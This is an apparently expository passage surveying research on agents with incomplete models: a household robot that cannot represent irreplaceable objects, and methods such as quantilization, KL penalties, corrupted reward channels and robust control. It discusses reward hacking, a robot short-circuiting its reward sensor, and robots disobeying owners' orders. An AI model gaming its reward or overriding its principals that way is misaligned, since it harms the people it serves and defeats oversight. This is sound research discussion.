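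The longer study *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls such a movement a "feature trace". Because the feature has to change in one direction throughout, a person who moves the arm through twenty positions has in effect ranked all twenty, which gives 190 ordered pairs. In experiments with a real robot arm and with people using a simulated one, Bobu and Tomlin's method needed less data than fitting a reward to whole demonstrations, and the learned reward generalized better.

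The 2022 study covers two settings. In one, the robot detects from a correction that its features are incomplete and then asks for traces. In the other, the person chooses the features and teaches each one separately before demonstrating the task.

In both settings the new idea comes from the person. The owner could teach the household robot about irreplaceability by handing it a series of objects, from old letters to a plastic spoon, but she would have to know that it lacked the concept. The robot's measurements would also have to distinguish replaceable objects from irreplaceable ones. If an original letter and a photocopy look the same on its camera, no series of objects will teach the robot to treat them differently.

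### Missing and superfluous features

A designer could instead give the robot many features in advance and hope that the right ones are among them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the effects of having too many features with those of having too few. In its setup, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates would be better for her. She knows what she wants but may give the wrong order. If the robot's model is right, acting on its estimate is on average at least as good for her as always obeying, and better if she makes mistakes.

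A robot whose model includes unnecessary features obeys more often than it should, but it still does better than one that always obeys. If the model is missing features, the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend the more complex model to designers who want the robot to err on the side of obedience.

A robot that maximizes its estimate of the reward disobeys an order when no weighting it can represent makes the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give the example of three actions with the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so the robot never prefers the middle one. If it had a third feature on which the middle action scored 1 and the others 0, some weightings would make the middle action the best.

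Plan B is like the middle action because plan C is better under both H1 and H2. A robot that maximizes its estimate will therefore never obey an order to carry out plan B, however often its owner repeats it.

This suggests a test for missing features. Milli and colleagues show that if the robot uses the feature weights that make a person's orders most probable, it should nearly always obey her first order. If it is about to disobey that order, its features are probably incomplete, and it can switch to obeying her. Her larger hypothesis space then makes up for the gaps in the robot's, but only when she gives an order and knows better than the robot.

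The favourable result for superfluous features comes from a setting where the person gives an order at every step and no step affects the next. It is therefore weaker evidence about a robot that acts for long periods without orders and whose actions have lasting effects.

### Discovering new actions by exploring

An agent may also be unaware of things it can do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies this in Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. The agent is at first aware of only some of its actions, like a new player who hasn't realized that a video game also responds to eye movements. It knows that there may be more, and it has a special "explore" action that may reveal one.

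Let *D*(*t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. As long as no attempt is certain to succeed, Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to play near-optimally if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(t) = \infty$$

and that no method can guarantee this if the sum is finite. The probability that *T* attempts all fail is the product of the terms 1 − *D*(*t*), which is at most *e* to the power of minus the sum of the *D*(*t*). If the sum grows without limit, the probability of failure shrinks to zero.

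Learning takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the required reliability if the sum over the first *T* attempts grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *T*. If the sum grows only as fast as ln(ln *T*), learning takes exponential time.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Attempts for a 99 percent chance of discovery | Attempts for all but one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every time | 90 | 270 |
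| 1/(*t* + 1) | 99 | 999,999 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is Halpern and colleagues' own example, in which even an agent that explores forever has only a one-half chance of finding the missing action.

The first row fits an agent that tests options at random from a known, finite set. Halpern and colleagues argue that learning to fly a helicopter is like this, because one can divide the possible control movements into a finite number of options. They contrast this with a mathematician looking for a proof, who should grow more pessimistic the longer she fails to find one. Thinking of H3 seems closer to finding a proof, because the robot isn't working through a list and could reflect on cleaning methods for years without considering that some objects are irreplaceable.

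The algorithm doesn't require the number of actions, but it does require *D*(*t*). With 100 states and a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, for example, it explores each state until the *D*(*t*) add up to about 9, which takes 180 attempts if the chance of discovery is always 0.05. It then stops exploring, so an agent that overestimates this chance will stop too early. *D*(*t*) is as hard to specify as the likelihood of the catch-all, because both describe something nobody has thought of.

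The guarantee also assumes that finding something does not get harder when more actions are hidden. Halpern and colleagues construct a family of problems in which it does get harder. An agent with a limit on the number of actions can still do well in these problems, but one without a limit may get an arbitrarily small share of the best reward.

### Giving new concepts a value

Suppose the robot has noticed the misfit and acquired the concept of an irreplaceable object. Its reward functions don't account for irreplaceability, so it still can't compare plans on that basis.

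de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things in its model of the world, and designers usually define its goal in those terms. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it used to understand them, and its goal no longer refers to anything definite.

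Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He instead translates the goal into the new model. If *U* gives a value to each old state, and φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, then the value of a new state is the average of *U* under that distribution.

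To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation from old states to new ones. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should closely match the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold with the models swapped. The two models should also make matching predictions of what the agent will see. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of translations that minimizes it.

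He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the new ends matched the old ends, the new second and fourth positions matched the old second and third, and the new middle position matched each of those two with a probability of about one half. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. If the old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle position would be worth about 1.5.

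De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. A more important limitation for the robot is that a translated value is always an average of old values, so it can't fall outside their range. Under H1 and H2, the lowest reward for any plan is 5, so however the robot translates "the owner's letters are gone", the result can't be near −50. With a one-in-five chance that the clutter is irreplaceable, the robot would value plan C at no less than 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.4, whereas the onlooker who knows about H3 values it at −1.6.

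Translation can therefore preserve a goal when the new model describes the same things more accurately, as in the corridor, but it can't supply a value that was never in the old model. The robot that learns from corrections and feature traces gets both the feature and its value from the person. That seems unavoidable here, because how much the letters matter is a fact about the owner, and the robot can't work it out by improving its model of the room.

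### Limits of a larger model

Computation is one limit on enlarging a model. In the demonstration studies, Bobu and colleagues let each of the three weights take one of three values, which leaves 19 different weightings. The same grid has 58,025 weightings for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Their quicker method for pushes needs computation that grows only in proportion to the number of features. Even an algorithm that runs in polynomial time can be impractical. For a problem with ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, Halpern and colleagues' algorithm counts an action as known in a state only after trying it there about 64 billion times.

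A larger space also contains more reward functions that the evidence can't separate. Suppose the designer gives the robot a space rich enough to include H3, and the owner's choices have left only hypotheses under which plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 6. Plan C may have any value under these hypotheses, and further choices between A and B won't change their relative probabilities. If H3 has a probability of 0.94 and a strange hypothesis under which plan C is worth 1,000 has a probability of 0.06, then plan C's expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 1,000 = 13. This is more than plan B's 6, so the robot clears out the clutter although it is 94 percent sure that this is a disaster.

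The designer could prevent this by capping all rewards, for example at 50, which would bring plan C down to −44. But a cap on losses would make the worst disasters look no worse than moderate ones, and a cap on gains alone requires her to know in advance how good an outcome can be.

If the robot can ask its owner about plan C first, the rich space helps. The robot expects 13 from acting at once and about 66 from asking and then choosing, so it will ask, whereas the robot that knows only H1 and H2 never asks. But questions help only if the owner understands what she is approving, and a robot with a rich space could have very many plans to ask about.

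The hardest limit is that the robot needs a correction to notice that its model is missing something, and a correction usually comes after the robot has acted. Someone who sees a cup moving towards her can push the robot's arm before the coffee spills, but the owner may not find out that her letters are gone until the next day.

Halpern and colleagues' model leaves this problem out. Their "explore" action never changes the state, so thinking only takes time. But once the agent knows about an action, the algorithm assumes that the action yields the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough, which would lead the robot to try plan C early. Their standard of near-optimal play also starts from the worst state the agent could be in, so a robot that ruins the household can still meet it, as with Leike and colleagues' standard.

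An agent that keeps optimizing while it learns may therefore carry out a harmful plan before it learns enough to reject it. Suppose that each day there is a 5 percent chance that the robot learns of H3, and a 5 percent chance that its search turns up a plan like C, which it carries out unless it has already learned of H3. The robot then carries out the harmful plan about 49 percent of the time. If it searches less hard and the daily chance of finding such a plan falls to 0.5 percent, the figure drops to about 9 percent. An onlooker who knew these rates could justify having the robot search less hard for a while, to give it more time to learn of H3. The robot can't make that calculation until it gives some probability to a discovery like H3. Until then, it can see only that a weaker search finds worse plans.

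## Optimizing less hard: what it guarantees without a model of the failure

An agent that optimizes less hard can limit the damage from a possibility that neither it nor its designer has thought of. It does this by staying close to a base distribution, a distribution over acts that usually describes ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour seldom leads to some disaster, an agent that departs from it only a little will seldom cause that disaster either.

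### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor defined the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it accidentally causes a crash.

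A quantilizer ranks acts by expected proxy reward and selects from the top until the selected acts make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base weights. (If the last act takes the total past *q*, only the part of its weight needed to reach *q* counts.) With *q* = 1, the agent samples from the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the acts with nonzero base weight.

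Let γ(*a*) be the base weight of act *a*, and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops the low-ranked acts and scales up the others by 1/*q*, so for every act

$$P(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all acts gives

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

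The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The proof assumes nothing about the cost except that it is never negative, so the bound covers harms nobody has thought of. The robot could apply the bound without H3 or a catch-all.

Taylor also showed that no rule can earn more proxy reward than a quantilizer while respecting this bound for every cost function. If a rule gave some act *a* a probability above γ(*a*)/*q*, it would break the bound for a cost function that is positive only for that act. The best rule within this limit therefore starts with the acts that have the highest proxy reward and gives each a probability of γ(*a*)/*q* until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

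Suppose the proxy overrates acts by *d* on average under the base distribution, counting underrated acts as zero. If we treat this overrating as the cost, the bound also implies that the quantilizer's expected true reward is at most *d*/*q* below its expected proxy reward.

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* acts from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. A given act appears among the draws with probability at most *n*γ(*a*), so the same bound holds with *n* in place of 1/*q*. Anyone with a generative model, a program that produces samples of ordinary behaviour, can run best-of-*n*. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats sampling from a suitably conditioned model as the natural way to build a quantilizer, though LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical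 design.

### Penalizing distance from the base distribution

Companies that train language models on a learned reward usually stay near the original model in a different way. They subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. If *R* is the proxy reward and *k* the strength of the penalty, the agent looks for the distribution *P* that maximizes

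$$E_P[R(a)] - k\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The solution is

$$P^*(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{R(a)/k}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective, for any *P*, as *k* ln *Z* minus *k* times the divergence of *P* from *P*\*. That divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so *P*\* is best. A large *k* keeps the agent at the base distribution, and a *k* near 0 makes it a maximizer.

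This rule protects against unforeseen harm less reliably than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer caps how much more probable any single act can become. The KL divergence measures the average of the logarithm of that increase, which can stay small even when one act becomes much more probable. Suppose the base distribution picks plan C 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.31 has a divergence of ln(1/0.31), or 1.17 nats, and picks plan C about 3 percent of the time. Another distribution with the same divergence could pick it 40 percent of the time.

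The KL-penalized rule also depends on the size of a score, while a quantilizer uses only the ranking. If an act's score is far too high, the KL-penalized rule gives the act more probability the larger the error is.

### The robot's results

Suppose the household robot's base distribution matches its owner's habits, and she chooses plan A with probability 0.69, B with 0.30 and C with 0.01. The robot ranks C first and B second. With *q* = 0.31, the quantilizer keeps only those two plans and picks B with probability 30/31.

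| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −50 |
| Always plan A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Base distribution | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 4.75 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.31 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 4.2 |
| KL rule, *k* = 4 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| KL rule, *k* = 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.4 |

The quantilizer avoids nearly all of the maximizer's loss. Plan C's cost, measured as its shortfall from plan A, is 55. The base distribution then has an expected cost of 0.55 and the quantilizer 1.77, which is exactly 1/0.31 times as much. The KL rule with *k* = 4 does nearly as well, but if plan C had a proxy reward of 20 instead of 10.5, this rule would pick it 27 percent of the time and its expected true reward would be about −9.8, while the quantilizer's result would not change.

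Still, both rules do worse than the owner's own habits, and with these weights no choice of *q* below 1 or of *k* would change that. Replacing plan A with plan B gains only 1, and the loss from tripling a small chance of plan C outweighs that gain. If plan B keeps its weight of 0.30, quantilizing beats ordinary behaviour only if the base weight of plan C is below about one in 183, and the KL rule does so only if it is below about one in 890. According to *When to use quantilization*, a quantilizer is the best choice if some acts are fairly common and much better than imitation, and otherwise imitation is best. Plan B is such an act, but plan C ranks above it, so the robot can't favour plan B without some risk of plan C.

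A slightly more reckless owner makes the robot much worse. With base weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and *q* = 0.30, the quantilizer picks plan C one time in six and earns about −3.3, against 2.5 for the base distribution. The rule and the reward functions are the same as before, so it was the low base weight on plan C that did the protecting. The owner seldom clears out the clutter because she knows that some of it matters, and a robot that stays close to her habits benefits from this knowledge without representing it. (Whether a robot that trusts its own calculation has a reason to do so is a separate question.)

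### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compared quantilizing with maximizing in a setting where the agent learns about rewards by visiting states. In some states the reward it observes is false. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

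If any reward might be false in any way, the task is hopeless. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can then bring its worst-case loss below half of the greatest possible loss. They therefore add assumptions:

- At most *m* of the *N* states have false rewards.
- The agent can reach every state, and can stay in any state it likes.
- Good states are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, for every δ.

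Even so, an agent that maximizes observed reward can fail almost completely, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which both lose 1 − 1/*N* of reward per step in the long run, or 0.999 with a thousand states. The Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability, but the agent learns about each state's reward only from inside that state, and no observation can show it which states give false rewards. It settles on the state that looks best under its prior, and that state's observed reward may be false.

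Their quantilizer visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With the best choice of δ, its average loss per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/N}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is false, the best threshold is about 0.97. About 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the false one about one time in 32 and otherwise gets at least 0.97. Its average loss is at most about 0.06.

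This guarantee is about the worst case. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would gain nothing if false rewards were scattered at random. It helps when the false rewards are exactly where a maximizer would go, as in the shower example.

What the agent randomizes over matters too. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a single action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and all the others lead to a state that looks worth 1 but is worth 0. The softmax rule, the KL-penalized rule with equal base weights on all actions, almost always ends up in the false state because most actions lead there. The quantilizer picks between the two states and lands in the false one half the time. So someone has to know enough to choose a suitable base distribution. Their general version of the quantilizer, for agents that can't stay in one state, has to find policies that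 draw their reward from different states, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

### A capable agent with a fixed proxy

Everitt and colleagues study environments with few enough states to visit one by one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about her preferences to make maximization safe when the number of possible outcomes is vast. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed beforehand. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

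Marklund and colleagues measure performance against two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do with a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialized controller falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best a fully informed agent can do while maximizing a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent may make the world uninhabitable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *v* between the two baselines.

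Their main theorem assumes that the outcomes the agent can reach tell it nothing about which outcomes are good, and that the reward of one outcome tells it nothing about the reward of any other. To reach the threshold, the proxy must then carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Bern(*x*) is the distribution of a coin with a chance *x* of heads. The number *p* is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which an agent that tries to bring about one particular outcome can succeed. The number ε is the value of maximizing an unrelated reward function, plus half its standard deviation.

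If *v* is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no particular outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy must carry about 4 billion bits, which requires at least that many yes-or-no answers from people. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far larger. For an agent that maintains software, they estimate that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes to allow for those that turn out to be unattainable.

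That estimate seems too high, because the theorem counts only the information needed to identify some safe outcome, which is much less than a full description if safe outcomes are common. The assumption that rewards are unrelated is also severe, since people who learn that somebody treasures one letter can guess how she feels about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same reward, but the groups must still be independent. The result is best read as a warning about what happens when a designer's information doesn't generalize.

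They then turn to limited capability, using the KL-penalized rule. The base distribution is an even mixture of the best policies one can choose without any information. For any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying that many bits and a penalty strength with which the agent does better than this uninformed baseline, provided that some policies in the mixture may turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

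The theorem shows only that some proxy and some optimization strength work, and the designer may not have that proxy. The robot's own proxy, with the base weights of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, does worse than the base distribution at every strength. Marklund and colleagues also say that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce, and suggest letting it keep learning what the designer wants.

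### Rare acts with enormous scores

The KL penalty can fail even when the proxy is accurate nearly everywhere. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error, and ask how often the error is extreme under the base distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, an agent can achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution.

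Suppose a base act scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and the agent raises that probability to 10/*t*. Its expected proxy reward rises by at least about 10. The agent's divergence from the base distribution is 0.15 nats when *t* is 1,000 and 0.0003 nats when *t* is a million. With *t* at a million, the agent behaves almost exactly like the base distribution, except that once in 100,000 acts it does something the base distribution would do once in 10¹⁸. If the base distribution were light-tailed, with probability *e* to the power −*t* of scoring above *t*, the divergence would be about 10 nats however high the agent set *t*.

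A quantilizer can't make an act ten trillion times more probable, because it multiplies an act's probability by at most 1/*q*, but it can still be useless. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among acts whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer with a small *q* does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, acts above a very high threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones, because their high scores come from error alone.

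If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail when the errors are not independent. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed around 0. The proxy is exact unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, in which case it has a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, yet almost all the highest scores go to acts whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and the average true reward of the top-scoring acts tends to 0.

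Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched directly for text with very high scores. An agent that produced the best string 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so the search found no way to gain much reward with little divergence.

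Light tails in the proxy suggest that its errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward, which would explain why training against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Limiting the range of rewards is one remedy for heavy tails, but it has the same drawbacks as the cap that would have saved the clutter.

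### Where the base distribution comes from

The robot has to learn its owner's habits, and the learned base distribution is another model that may be wrong. Suppose the robot has watched her choose a plan 100 times, never plan C, and estimates her habits by adding one imaginary observation of each plan to the real ones. It gives plan C a weight of 1/103. If she would really choose plan C once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.31 picks it about 310 times as often as she would. The bound guarantees a factor of at most 3.2, but only relative to the learned distribution.

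Now suppose the robot enters a house of a kind it has never seen. It has no relevant observations, so the same method gives each plan a weight of 1/3. The quantilizer then always carries out plan C, since C alone fills the best 31 percent of the distribution. A better learner would carry over more from the first house, but its hypotheses about how the new owner's habits resemble the old owner's may again omit the truth. The protection is weakest in unfamiliar situations, which is also where the robot's reward function is least reliable.

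Even an accurate base distribution may become dangerous as the world changes. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* raises the possibility that a quantilizer could solve its problem by building a maximizer. Almost nobody completes an ordinary task that way today, so the base distribution gives it very little probability. In a world full of highly capable AI systems, the tools would be readily available, and building a maximizer might be common.

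### Many choices in a row

An agent that chooses repeatedly runs the risk each time. With the first set of base weights, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.31 has a 96 percent chance of carrying out plan C at least once in 100 independent choices, compared with 63 percent for the base distribution. If the harms from separate choices simply add up, the expected total is still at most 1/*q* times what ordinary behaviour would cause.

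The bound is much weaker if the harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, a robot might decide each day for ten days whether to throw away one of ten copies of a family photograph. The owner would throw one away half the time. The loss matters only if all ten go, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024 under her habits. The robot's proxy rewards a tidy house, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2, applied to each day's choice, throws away a copy every day. It is certain to destroy all ten, even though it never makes a single act more than twice as probable as she would.

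The robot could avoid this by quantilizing over whole sequences of choices, so that the bound applies to the total harm. But then it can hardly optimize, because to keep the total harm over 100 choices within 100 times the base distribution's, it can raise the probability of its preferred acts by a factor of only about 1.05 per choice on average. A commenter on *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* saw no way to quantilize 100 decisions in a row unless the base distribution was already very close to the desired behaviour.

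### Experiments on how hard to optimize

Researchers can easily vary the strength of optimization in best-of-*n* by changing *n*. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the base distribution is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.3 nats for 75 draws. With 75 draws, best-of-*n* selects a top-scoring exploit 53 percent of the time if the exploit's base probability is 1 percent, and 7 percent of the time if it is 0.1 percent.

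*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a case where one can calculate the true reward exactly. Acts are numbers between 0 and 1 with a uniform base distribution, the proxy reward is the number itself, and the true reward is a different function. A simple version, with an invented true reward of *x* − *x*¹², shows what happens. The average true reward under best-of-*n* is

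$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+12}$$

It is 0.42 for a single draw, rises to 0.55 for three or four draws, and falls to 0.10 for a hundred. The paper proves that at least one such hacking threshold exists, and an algorithm for setting the strength relies on this result. The paper also studies soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* acts and then picks one at random with a preference for higher scores, so that one overrated act doesn't determine the choice.

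Robots that run on large neural networks show a similar problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidate actions grows, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

Penalizing unfamiliar answers may work better than softening the choice, though. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and each answer's score combined the reward model's rating with a penalty for unfamiliarity. The penalty was based on how badly one network predicted the output of another, random network, since such predictions are poor on inputs unlike those in training. The combined score beat either signal alone for most numbers of answers. The paper reports that it also resisted reward hacking better than three soft rules, including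 softmax selection, and that adding a soft rule to the penalty gave about the same stability as the penalty alone. This fits the robot's results, in which the low base weight on plan C mattered more than the random draw. The penalty works on the same principle, and it also depends on a model that can recognize what is unfamiliar.

Researchers can find the threshold in such experiments when they know the true reward or have a stand-in for it. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* observes that a quantilizer has an adjustable setting, but that there is no clear guidance on how far one can safely adjust it. Suppose the owner chooses plan C only once in 1,000 times and still chooses plan B with probability 0.30. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.301 raises the robot's average true reward from about 5.2 to 5.8. At *q* = 0.01 the average is 0.4, but the robot still carries out plan B nine times out of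 ten. An owner who tried that setting five times would have a 59 percent chance of seeing only good results.

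## Whether the hedge is rational for an agent that distrusts its model

The household robot calculates that it gives up almost 4 points of expected reward whenever it uses a quantilizer with *q* = 0.31 instead of carrying out plan C. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have suggested several reasons why a robot that distrusts its model might be right to accept that loss.

### Robust control

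The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from control engineering for decision-makers who suspect that their model is only roughly right. The decision-maker imagines an opponent, called nature, who may replace her probability distribution *q* over states with a worse one, *p*. Nature pays a price proportional to the KL divergence between the two, which economists usually call relative entropy. If *u*(*a*) is the reward of act *a*, she ranks acts by

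$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(a)] + \lambda\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \Big\} = -\lambda \ln E_q\big[e^{-u(a)/\lambda}\big]$$

If λ is high, nature makes only small changes to the model, so the ranking is close to that of ordinary expected reward. A low λ means the agent strongly fears that its model is wrong.

Suppose the robot has thought of H3 but gives it a probability of only 0.01, with 0.495 each for H1 and H2. Plan C then has an expected reward of 9.9 and plan B 6.5, so a maximizer chooses plan C. With λ = 10, nature raises the probability of H3 from 0.01 to 0.81 when the robot evaluates plan C. That lowers plan C's value to −6.1, while plan B's stays at 6.5. The robot chooses plan B for any λ below about 19. Even if H3 has a probability of one in a million, a λ of 4 is low enough for the robot to choose plan B.

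*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives this method an axiomatic basis. The decision-maker has a set of "structured" models, which she has substantive reasons to consider, as a government might have a set of climate models. Because she fears that none of them is correct, she also considers "unstructured" models, which are any other probability distributions, and takes them less seriously the further they are from the nearest structured one. If λ is infinite, she considers only the structured models and prepares for the worst of them. She is then cautious about which of her models is right, but doesn't worry that they may all be wrong.

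The axioms describe two preferences. She firmly prefers one act to another only if the fearful ranking favours it whichever structured model she starts from. This leaves many pairs of acts unranked. Since she has to choose anyway, her second preference ranks every pair and resolves the open cases cautiously. To allow for fear of misspecification, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have to weaken the independence axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility under which mixing two options with the same third one never reverses their order. (Economists still dispute whether ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, can be rational at all.)

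A fixed λ doesn't change with experience. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani lets the agent's concern about misspecification fall when its models explain its past observations well and rise when they don't. The agent starts with a prior over its structured models, evaluates each act by robust control under each model, and averages the results. Lanzani argues that having no such concern is hard to defend, because an agent that fully trusts wrong models may in the long run earn less than a safe option would have guaranteed.

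How an agent's fear that its models are wrong develops depends on how strictly it judges them. A lenient agent puts most misfits down to chance and ends up maximizing expected reward under the models nearest to the truth. An agent that is too demanding treats every early misfit as serious and ends up preparing for the worst. An agent that adjusts its fear by a likelihood-ratio test falls between the two. Lanzani shows that only this kind of agent both secures the payoff it could guarantee in the worst case, even if its models are wrong, and, if one of them is right, loses no more than a Bayesian may lose by never trying some act.

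Such an agent may never settle on one policy. When a central bank follows a conservative monetary policy, its models fit the results well, so it distrusts them less and tries a more aggressive policy. Its models fit those results badly, so it returns to the conservative one. Lanzani also cites a study in which about 40 percent of people believed in a simplified, straight-line tax schedule, though 20 percent fewer acted on that belief. An agent whose distrust depends on how well its models fit would behave like this.

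### Why the robot's worst case is 9

The actual robot has never thought of H3, so its distribution *q* covers only H1 and H2. If nature moved a share δ of the probability to H3, the KL divergence would include the term δ ln(δ/0), which is infinite. Nature can therefore only shift probability from H1 to H2.

| | No fear | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 6.5 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6 |
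| Plan C | 10.5 | 10.39 | 9.64 | 9 |

The robot's worst case for plan C is 9, which is better than plan B's best case of 7, so it clears out the clutter no matter how cautious it is.

Lanzani's version doesn't help either. His results on learning assume that the agent's models allow every outcome the world can produce, whereas H1 and H2 both rule out a reward of −50 from plan C. The fear would also fade too soon, because H2 is exactly right about plans A and B, and after years of these plans the robot would have hardly any fear left. Unlike a central bank, which can return to its earlier policy after a bad year, the robot can't bring back the letters.

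A defender might reply that robust control is meant for approximate models and shouldn't be expected to cover a missing concept. That describes the method reasonably well, but it gives up the claim that fear of misspecification justifies the hedge in cases of unawareness. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who thought it inappropriate to be "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad", but robust control protects only against dangers to which the agent already gives some probability, however small.

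### Other distances between distributions

The gap comes from the way KL divergence measures distance, so a different measure might close it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define their general criterion for any "statistical distance", which need only be zero when two distributions are the same, be positive otherwise, and meet a technical continuity condition. They call a distance a "divergence" only if it is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with probability zero under *q*. KL divergence and the Gini index, another common choice, both meet this condition, but some statistical distances do not.

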